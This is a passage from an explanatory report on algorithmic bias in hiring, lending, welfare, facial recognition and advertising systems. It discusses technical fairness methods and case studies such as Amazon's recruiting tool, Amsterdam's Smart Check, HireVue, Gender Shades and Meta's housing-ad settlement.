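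Deleting the column for sex, or words such as "women's", removes only the most obvious signals. Amazon's engineers stopped their recruiting tool from using particular terms, but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use others in the same way. Suppose five remaining details, such as a hobby, a degree subject or a first job, are each twice as common among women as among men and are otherwise unrelated. If half of all applicants are women, the odds that a file with all five belongs to a woman are 2⁵ to 1, a probability of about 97%. Giving each detail a slightly negative weight therefore has much the same effect as penalizing the deleted word, even if the system never infers anyone's sex.

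After deleting applicants' sex from a system's inputs, engineers can train a second model to predict it from the inputs that remain. If the predictions are much better than chance, those inputs still contain information about sex. But almost every useful input is correlated with some protected trait, so a company that deleted all such inputs would have little left to predict with.

A narrower test checks whether an input helps the model only because it reveals the trait. The law firm Relman Colfax applied it to Upstart, a US lending platform whose model uses data on borrowers' education. Upstart had agreed to independent monitoring in 2020 after two advocacy groups raised concerns about discrimination. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin or sex. Some inputs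 did predict whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that they helped the model mainly for that reason. Yet the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants. The monitor also cautioned that a model can combine inputs into a proxy that a test of single inputs would miss.

Some proxies are easier to recognise, such as the default rates of particular colleges. The National Law Review describes a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender whose models allegedly used these rates, which led to worse results for some racial groups. Such a model marks a reliable borrower down because of other people who went to her college. Removing an input like that may reduce accuracy somewhat. It can also introduce errors, because the same fact can mean different things in different groups, as it did for the women borrowers in the study by Coots and colleagues.

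### Fairness constraints and cut-offs

Ordinary training looks for the weights that produce the fewest errors. Training under a fairness constraint also penalises a gap between groups:

total penalty = prediction errors + λ × gap in selection rates

When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on the procedure. As the engineers raise λ, the procedure allows more errors in order to shrink the gap. The engineers need data on the sex of the people in the training files, but the finished scorer does not need that data for new applicants.

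A scoring model that isn't given applicants' sex can help women only by rewarding features that are more common among women. It might raise the score of a man who took two years off to look after his children and do nothing for a woman with a conventional career. A fairness constraint has failed if the gap between men's and women's pass rates closes in the training data but reopens among new applicants, or if more women pass but the share of them who can do the job falls.

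The company could keep the scores and lower the cut-off for everyone. If both sexes' scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering a cut-off that passes 20% of men and 12% of women until it passes 50% of men would pass 37% of women. The impact ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.74, which is still below 0.8. Recruiters would also have to read 870 files instead of 320 for every 2,000 applicants, half of them women.

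A separate, lower cut-off for women could equalise the selection rates without adding to the recruiters' work, but US employers can't lawfully use one. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden them to "use different cutoff scores" for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to public employment offices that had ranked job seekers against others of their own race. Even if a résumé scorer doesn't count as a test, treating two identical files differently because of sex would still be disparate treatment. Lenders face a similar ban. In Britain, an employer may favour someone from an under-represented group only when choosing between equally qualified candidates, and not as a routine policy.

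The case for separate cut-offs is strongest when the scores are wrong. If women who score 0.52 do the job as well as men who score 0.60, a common cut-off holds women to a higher standard, and separate cut-offs correct this. They are also more transparent than a constraint that has a similar effect through proxies.

Opponents object that a person's result would then depend on her group, and that a man with a score of 0.55 would lose his place to a woman with a lower score. They can also argue that a company may not be able to tell whether it is correcting an error or granting a preference, because it has to judge from records that may be biased. The first objection is weaker if the same score reflects different ability in men and women, but the second is hard to answer without evidence from something like a paid trial shift. A US employer with such evidence can still use it lawfully, by finding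 the input that understates women's ability and fixing or removing it.

### Narrowing the use

If the gap remains, the company can use the scorer for fewer decisions. It could switch the scorer off for jobs where it has an adverse impact, or use it only to move strong applicants to the front of the queue while recruiters read every other file. This gives up much of the saving that justified the scorer, and it may change little in practice. The software is still rejecting people if the applicants at the front take most of the interview slots, or if recruiters begin to treat an ordinary score as a bad one. The company can check by counting how many of the other applicants get an interview.

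### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

The engineers can also build many versions of the scorer and choose among them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each are capable, and two scorers each make 40 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate. The first rejects 20 capable women and passes 20 men who can't do the job, so it passes 70 men and 30 women. The second wrongly rejects ten people and wrongly passes ten people of each sex, so it passes 50 men and 50 women.

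Researchers call this model multiplicity. Even one training procedure, run repeatedly on the same files, can produce different models because it makes random choices, such as the order in which it processes the files. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) warns that decisions about individuals can become arbitrary as a result. One version might reject an applicant whom an equally accurate version would accept.

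Black and colleagues argue that an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists, and that companies should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for one. At present, the rejected applicant usually has to produce the alternative, without the company's data or engineers. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy, so comparing selection rates too takes little extra work. The proposed duty would also require a company to record why it stopped searching.

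*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that a less discriminatory alternative is harder to define than it seems. With hindsight, anyone can write a rule that beats the company's model. The rule accepts exactly those people in the old files who succeeded, and everyone who applied later. It is perfectly accurate on the first group and has no disparity on the second, but no employer could use it. Laufer and colleagues therefore count a model as less discriminatory only if it can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on new people as the company's model, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to consider, for example, whether a complicated alternative had merely memorised the files.

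They also prove that deciding whether a fairer rule of equal value to the company exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is only a weak excuse for companies, because a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a rule very close to the least discriminatory one. Real companies have only samples, but other researchers have developed practical methods for several common types of model.

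*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a rule for when to stop searching, which addresses sceptics' worry that a search could go on forever. The company decides what it costs to train one more model and what a given reduction in the gap is worth to it. If training costs $50 and a reduction of one percentage point is worth $10,000, it can stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.005 points. The method calculates an upper limit on that expected gain, which the company could show a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. The rule covers only retraining, so the company may still find a better model by changing the data or the target.

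A company may also want to show that no alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a statistical test for this. Under this test, a model qualifies as an alternative only if it is at least as accurate for both groups, which is stricter than requiring equal accuracy overall.

In Upstart's case, the monitor tried different combinations of inputs and training settings and found models with smaller disparities for Black applicants. Their measured accuracy was slightly lower than that of Upstart's own model, but within its margin of uncertainty. The monitor considered that good enough. Upstart said the monitor's model would unacceptably compromise accuracy and offered its own alternative, which the monitor did not validate. During the search, which took nearly two years, Upstart replaced the original model.

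The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the existing model's measured accuracy exactly, companies will rarely if ever adopt one. That seems right, because two models almost never have exactly the same accuracy. Upstart's concern also has merit, since a company that accepted a small loss at every update could lose a lot of accuracy over several years.

Choosing a model for its racial impact also carries some legal risk in the US. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Black and colleagues argue that the case concerned the use of race in decisions about individuals, and that a developer comparing whole models makes no such decision. They accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably object to both practices, given its stance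 on neutral actions meant to alter racial balance. King and Wang (2024) discuss whether *Ricci*, the firefighters' case, lets an employer adopt an alternative on its own initiative. As with cancelling a scorer, a company faces less legal risk if it searches for an alternative before the model scores any real applicants.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) greatly reduced disparities between groups with almost no loss of accuracy, although many researchers had assumed that a fairer model must be a less accurate one. They used data from public programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, each of which could serve only a limited number of people. They adjusted the cut-offs by group so that each programme would reach the same share of the people in need in every group. The result is good evidence for programmes that hand out help,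 but it is less useful to a US employer, who can't adjust cut-offs by group.

Laufer and colleagues calculated when a conflict between accuracy and equal selection rates becomes unavoidable. They measure a model's value to the company as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ here is the weight given to false positives. In the earlier pool, 40% of the 600 people in group A and 30% of the 400 in group B are qualified, so a perfect scorer would select the groups at those different rates. If λ is 1, passing 40 unqualified people from group B as well would equalise the rates with the least loss of value. The scorer would then pass every qualified person and 40 of the 640 unqualified ones, for a value of 1 − 0.0625, or about 0.94.

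Equalising selection rates has to lower a scorer's value only if that value is above 0.94. The company's revised scorer passed 60% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified ones, so its value is 0.50. In principle, then, both its fairness and its accuracy could improve a lot. But the calculation covers every conceivable rule, including rules based on perfect information about who is qualified, so engineers may not be able to build a better scorer from the inputs they have.

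Laufer and colleagues also tested simple retraining. They trained thousands of models on two public datasets, repeatedly drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest gap and checked it on fresh data. On census data about who earns more than $50,000, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than average, with no significant loss of value. One set of random forests, a more complex type of model, gained value, but its gap shrank by only about 1 point. Logistic regression reduced the gap by 1.7 points and lost some value. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the original gap was small, retraining did not reduce it significantly.

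For the call-centre scorer, narrowing the gap between men's and women's selection rates by 4.5 points could raise the women's rate from 12% to 16.5% and the impact ratio to about 0.83. Narrowing it by 1 point would raise the ratio to only 0.65. Some improvement may well be possible without a trade-off, but it may not be enough to meet the fairness requirement.

The search can also miss the least discriminatory model. With the decision trees, the chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 on fresh data 73% of the time. On the German data, no method picked correctly more than 2% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing a company just because it rejected a model that later turned out to be fairer.

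### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to be fair and had time and expert advice when it built Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the Pulitzer Center also published their story as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers decided which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors more often and save €2.4 million a year.

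The engineers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each input adds to a score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out sex, nationality, age and likely proxies such as postcodes. A score above 0.56 led to a flag. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would then check the flag, another would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit.

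The city consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which objected in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. The council argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs, including age, and went ahead.

The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. By Lighthouse Reports' figures, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. Among people whose applications were in order, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch, a much wider gap. But a smaller share of flags were wrong for non-Dutch applicants (33%) than for Dutch ones (40%), so by that measure the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

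The team reweighted the training data by whether applicants had a Western nationality, and the gap in wrongful flags by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women, and the existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that reweighting could leave migrant women worse off even if migrants as a whole were not, and that the city would struggle to detect this.

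The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The table shows which group each process wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
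| Parenthood | No figures | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by a wider margin | Applicants with children |

Lighthouse Reports found that the model also led to more investigations, which were about as likely as before to find a problem. The model probably flagged more people because more than half of the files in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. For Dutch applicants, the first model caught about 44% of the files that deserved investigation and flagged 26% of those that didn't. At those rates, if 70 of 1,000 applications deserved investigation, it would flag about 31 correctly and 240 wrongly. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have fixed the new bias.

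Some of that reversal could be chance. If half the applicants in the pilot were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

The city's account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists' version is easier to check because they published their code and the combined results. However, those results came from tests the city ran for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

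That was the official reason for stopping. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, the same month de Zwart advised the city to stop using the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure had been growing. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot with a heavily biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The project's manager wanted about another year to refine the model, but the council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

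Stopping was reasonable because the model was flagging more people without clearly doing the job better. But the city had asked for certainty that the model would not discriminate, a standard its caseworkers could not have met either. The city returned the screening to them, although its analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

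## Company projects that were cancelled, paused or cut back

Amsterdam gave a public reason for dropping Smart Check and helped journalists examine the results, but companies rarely do either. The public learns about their decisions mostly from leaks, press statements and legal settlements, and a company may have reasons besides the one it gives.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon began building software in 2014 to find and rank job candidates. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is a Reuters report based on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with the project. One of them said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people. Amazon's workforce more than tripled between June 2015 and the Reuters report, to 575,700.

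Amazon's team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people. It built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Candidates received one to five stars. The team trained the models on résumés that people had sent to the company over ten years, most of which came from men.

By 2015 the company had noticed that the software did not rate men and women evenly for software development and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as common programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on men's résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". These last two patterns are probably related, because a skill that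 nearly everyone lists can't distinguish applicants, so training gives more weight to whatever does vary, including writing style.

Amazon's engineers made the software neutral to the terms they had found, but it could still have used other proxies. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team because executives had lost hope for the project.

The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of positions, and the sources said Amazon shut the project down with the technology returning results "almost at random". Software can be nearly random and biased at once. Suppose its scores have no relation to ability, but it deducts half a star whenever the word "women's" appears. The ranking would be useless for finding good engineers and would still, on average, put the captain of a women's chess club below an equally able man. The project's design may explain some of the randomness.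 With 500 models and 50,000 terms, the engineers had up to 25 million weights to estimate, and if each model learned only from résumés for its own job and location, many models would have had far too few résumés.

Going by the Reuters report, Amazon's team seems to have kept working on the tool for a year or more after the company noticed that it discriminated against women. This suggests that the bias alone did not end the project, although people often say it did. Executives may have lost hope because they could never be sure the bias was gone, because the recommendations were poor, or both. Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems, so there is no official explanation to compare with those from anonymous sources.

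It is also unclear whether the tool affected real candidates. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates". The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. If they did, the tool was already in limited use when Amazon withdrew it, and some women may have missed a chance at a job.

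Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of its screening system for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles, according to one source. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue sells software for recorded video interviews. Applicants answer set questions on camera, and employers can have a model rate each applicant's suitability and traits such as "dependability" and "emotional intelligence". Until 2020 the models used facial movements, such as smiling or furrowing the brow, along with the applicant's words and voice. About 700 companies used HireVue, though its chief executive, Kevin Parker, said only about a fifth of customers chose the automated assessment.

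HireVue's facial analysis attracted the most criticism. In 2019 the privacy organisation EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021). Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) quotes Lisa Feldman Barrett, a researcher on emotion, who said that a face on its own does not reveal emotion or character. A model that rewards smiling could also mark down an applicant with partial facial paralysis. EPIC and Barrett were objecting to the method, and neither had measured how HireVue's models treated different groups.

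HireVue removed facial analysis from new assessments in March 2020, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, but did not announce this until January 2021. HireVue (2021) said that software for analysing language had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4% even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker added that public concern had made such a small gain not worth having, and he acknowledged to Wired that the outcry was a factor in the decision.

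HireVue said it removed facial analysis because the feature added little value and caused public concern. It did not say it had found the feature to be biased. EPIC's complaint probably contributed to the concern, since the removal came only months later. The claim of low value fits somewhat poorly with HireVue's earlier marketing, in which facial analysis was a "keystone feature", according to John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC. Either better language software had quickly made the feature redundant, or it had never added much and employers had paid to judge applicants on something nearly irrelevant.

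HireVue kept some voice analysis. Zuloaga told SHRM that pauses and tone were small factors in the models and that the company was reviewing them for bias. The argument against facial analysis, that a small factor isn't worth keeping if it worries people, would also apply to pauses and tone. HireVue may have kept them because the public had paid them less attention.

HireVue published an audit on the day it announced the removal, but it had made the change ten months earlier. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, presents the audit and the removal as separate. ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, carried out the audit. It concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but it had examined only one representative use, the hiring of people early in their careers.

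ORCAA also advised HireVue to investigate how its software scored people with different accents. Another problem was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the software often couldn't score reliably. It therefore sent a disproportionate number of minority candidates to human reviewers. That may have been the right way to handle an unreliable score, but it meant these candidates went through a different process from everyone else.

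In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom the software company Intuit had turned down for a promotion after a HireVue interview. The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers. HireVue said that the complaint had no merit and that Intuit had not used HireVue's AI assessment.

### Gender Shades and the limits on facial recognition

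IBM, Microsoft and Amazon sold general-purpose face software that customers could build into their own products. Much of the early evidence that such software worked better for some groups than others came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that classify a face as male or female.

Existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of one widely used set. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person's sex, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

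The products classified between 88% and 94% of all faces correctly, but darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and at least 61% of each product's errors. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments had caused this, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South African members alone, whose portraits were similar in quality, and found much the same pattern.

The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before Buolamwini and Gebru publicly named the companies. All three released new versions within about seven months. In August 2018, a second test on the same photographs also included Amazon's Rekognition.

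| Product | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 points |

On its own replica of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, much lower than the 16.97% found in the independent test. IBM had counted only the classifications in which its software was at least 99% confident. A customer whose application used every classification would have seen an error rate closer to 16.97%.

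*Saving Face* (2020) tested the products on a different set of photographs and found that the gap between the best and worst groups in classifying sex had shrunk to 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. But both companies' products had gaps of about 29 points in estimating age, which the earlier tests had not covered. The researchers suggested that public audits may lead companies to fix only the task that the auditors tested.

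Police mainly want facial recognition to identify people, which is also a different task from classifying faces as male or female. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, published a study of 189 algorithms that included a task closer to police use, checking whether two photographs showed the same person. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. A false match can lead police to arrest the wrong person.

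In May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the country. Within four days in June, all three American companies announced limits on facial recognition.

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 June 2020 | 10 June 2020 | 11 June 2020 |
| What it ruled out | Offering general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software | Police use of Rekognition for one year | Sales to US police departments until there is a national law |
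| What could continue | Support for existing clients | Use by others, such as groups fighting human trafficking | Sales to other customers |
| Main reason it gave | Opposition to mass surveillance, racial profiling and rights violations | Giving Congress time to write rules | The need for a law grounded in human rights |

IBM went furthest, at least in what it announced. In IBM's (2020) letter to members of Congress, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, called for suppliers and users to test AI for bias, particularly in law enforcement, and to have those tests audited. He did not mention errors in IBM's own software. ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* cites a report that the company would keep supporting existing clients. CNBC reported at the time, citing an unnamed source, that the business had not brought in significant revenue. If so, IBM gave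 up little revenue, though this does not show that the principle was insincere.

Microsoft's pledge stopped no current sales, because the company was not selling facial-recognition technology to US police departments at the time, according to its president, Brad Smith (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Smith also warned that if responsible companies all left the market, less scrupulous ones would take it over. Matt Cagle of the ACLU welcomed the companies' decisions, "as little and as late as it may be", but accused Microsoft of backing state laws that would legitimise police use of the technology.

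Amazon reversed its position when it paused police use of Rekognition for a year. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* notes that the company had long defended police use and had disputed research on the software's errors. Its announcement was two paragraphs long, and BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police* reports that a spokeswoman declined to add anything. Amazon said it hoped the year would let Congress "implement appropriate rules". In May 2021, Dastin (2021) reported that the company had extended the pause until further notice, and according to Verdict it gave no reason. Congress had not passed a law by then, so the original reason still applied. Judging from the timing, the protests and the research on bias very probably influenced Amazon too.

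Microsoft made a broader change in June 2022, and this time it gave fairness as a reason. It announced that it would retire features that inferred a person's emotions, sex, age, hair or makeup from a photograph. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Customers also had to apply for permission to use facial recognition itself. The company said that researchers do not agree on what emotions are and that the link between expression and feeling varies between regions and groups. It added that misuse of the features could subject people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services.

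The retired features included the one that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested, even though Microsoft had almost closed its accuracy gap, so unequal accuracy can't have been the whole problem. Software that correctly classifies every woman as a woman could still help a business show women worse offers. Microsoft kept the features for controlled uses such as Seeing AI, its app for people with impaired sight, because they clearly benefit users in those cases.

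### Meta's advertising tools

An advertising system affects who hears that a flat is available, even though it does not reject anyone's application. Facebook's owner, Meta, offered landlords and estate agents a tool called Special Ad Audience. The advertiser supplied a list of existing customers, and the tool found other users who resembled them. A landlord with mostly white tenants could therefore advertise mostly to white people without asking to.

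Facebook had introduced the tool in 2019, after a settlement with civil rights groups, to replace a similar one. The new version left out data such as age, sex and postcode. Researchers from Northeastern University and the non-profit Upturn then found that it could produce audiences nearly as skewed as the old one's, because the remaining data acted as proxies for the omitted data.

A second problem arose after the advertiser had chosen an audience. Meta's delivery system predicted which members of that audience were most likely to respond and showed the advertisement mainly to them. If women had clicked on rental advertisements more often in the past, the system would show new ones to more women, even when the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

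The US housing department investigated Meta and referred the case to the Justice Department, which sued in June 2022 and announced a settlement at the same time. It was the Justice Department's first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the act protects. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the allegation.

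Meta agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements and not to provide targeting options that describe or relate to protected traits. It also had to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time according to the Justice Department. Meta was then earning that much roughly every 30 seconds, so the fine can hardly have influenced its decision to settle. Avoiding a long lawsuit and the resulting publicity was probably a stronger reason. Meta also dropped the tool for job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require.

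The more demanding requirement was a new delivery method, the Variance Reduction System. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, as an advertisement runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with everyone the advertiser made eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. It then adjusts delivery to bring the two groups closer. If half the eligible users are women but only 35% of the viewers so far are, the difference is 15 points, and the system would show the advertisement to more women. Under targets agreed with the government in January 2023, Meta had until the end of that year to bring the difference to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements by sex, and for 81% by race or ethnicity.

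Meta said in Nextgov's *Meta Settles With Justice On Discriminatory Housing Ads* (2022) that the method would make the audience for a housing ad "more closely" reflect the eligible audience. This measure is useful, but it takes the eligible audience as given. If a landlord advertises only in an area where 90% of residents are white, the system will aim for an audience that is 90% white. Meta also has to estimate users' race, so it may understate disparities, as lending audits can.

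The Meta case is better documented than most because the company had to report on its progress. According to the Justice Department, the settlement put Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026. Its terms applied only in the US. In October 2025 France's equality ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements in France amounted to indirect discrimination by sex. Meta disagreed with the decision.

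### The lending project that Google declined

In September 2020 a financial company asked Google's cloud business to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. The client thought AI could judge creditworthiness better than other methods. Google expected the market for such systems to be worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share, but it still turned the client down, as Reuters revealed in *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021).

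An ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside the company as Lemonaid, unanimously rejected the project in October 2020. Its members reasoned that the system would have to learn from past lending and would therefore risk repeating discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. They also adopted a policy of refusing all work related to creditworthiness until the company could resolve this concern.

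According to Claims Journal (2021), the committee wanted a general rule because it had already rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a committee member who ran responsible AI at Google Cloud, and her counterpart in sales were both eager for a broader ruling, since a clear policy would let salespeople stop pursuing deals that the committee was likely to block.

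The evidence about Google's motives is stronger than the evidence about Amazon's, because Pizzo Frey spoke on the record and Reuters quoted the policy. But this evidence is still the company's own account, and wanting to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity would have led to the same vote. The evidence that the system would have been unfair is much weaker, because Google had not built a model that anyone could test.

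A critic could object that if a history of discrimination were enough to rule out a lending model, the committee's argument would also rule out most existing ways of lending. Conventional credit scores are also based on past borrowing, and loan officers learn from past cases. Neither account mentions a comparison between the model and the client's current process, so the refusal may have left borrowers with a worse system. The client could also have found another supplier.

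The committee could reasonably defend its refusal. A cloud company supplies a system that someone else uses on people the company will never see, and it may have little control over the results. Refusing a proposal is also much cheaper than stopping after a pilot, as Amsterdam did. The committee also left open the possibility of AI lending later. It told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop such products one day, but that research into reducing bias had to catch up first. "Until that time, we are not in a position to deploy solutions," it wrote.

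Google also restricted software that reads emotions. In 2020 a company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers held back new services of this kind, partly because the facial cues associated with a feeling differ between cultures. A second Cloud committee then blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that Google had planned to add to a photo-analysis product. Google had sold a version that recognised joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015, and that version was under review but still available when Reuters published its story.

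### The Apple Card

The Apple Card, by contrast, stayed on the market after a public accusation of bias led to an official inquiry. Apple launched the credit card in 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got one and how much they could borrow. That November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was 10 times his wife's.

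The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021. Its staff analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar results.

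The bank could give lawful reasons for its decisions about the people who had complained, such as differences in credit scores, debts, income or missed payments. A lender assesses each applicant's own record, though many couples had assumed that shared finances meant equal credit. Someone who has mostly used a spouse's card as an additional cardholder may have a much shorter credit record than the spouse.

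Comparing spouses is a poor test of a credit model, because outsiders see the shared income and house but not the separate credit histories. The accusations could therefore have been sincere even if the system was lawful. The inquiry compared applicants on the factors the bank used, which was the right comparison for the legal question but can't settle whether those factors are fair. If women have shorter credit histories because accounts were traditionally in their husbands' names, a lender can treat applicants with equal histories the same and still lend women less. The department acknowledged that unequal access to credit persists even where lenders comply with the law.

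Goldman Sachs had answered the first complaints by saying that it did not know applicants' sex when it made decisions. Other data could still have acted as a proxy for sex, so only the analysis of outcomes could answer the accusation properly. The department did criticise the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, because applicants had been unable to find out why their limits differed. Apple later let couples co-own an account so that both could build a credit history. If Apple had withdrawn the card in November 2019, it would have removed a lawful product because of a misunderstanding that better explanations might have prevented.

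### More recent cases

Two of the clearer recent examples come from legal settlements. SafeRent Solutions sells scores that landlords use to screen tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued after a landlord's agent rejected her because of her score, although she had a housing voucher and a long record of paying rent on time. The plaintiffs argued that the scores counted credit history and unrelated debts but ignored the vouchers, which pay much of the rent, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

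In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of more than $2 million with SafeRent, which scores rental applicants for landlords. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants who use housing vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score. It can still score other applicants. SafeRent did not admit fault and said it still believed its scores were lawful. The fairness complaint is well documented, but the company said it settled because litigation was slow and expensive.

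In July 2025, the student lender Earnest settled with Massachusetts over its use of college default rates in lending. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test and oversee its models for unfair results. This is closer to fixing a project than cancelling it, since Earnest could keep lending with automated models.

The company did not announce in either case that it had tested a system, found it unfair and dropped it. Companies may still have made such decisions in 2025 and 2026 without disclosing them. The public learned of Google's refusal almost a year after the vote, and of Amazon's recruiting tool more than a year and a half after the company disbanded the team. Both stories came out only because people who knew about the decisions talked to a reporter.

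## What the collected cases show about why projects are shelved

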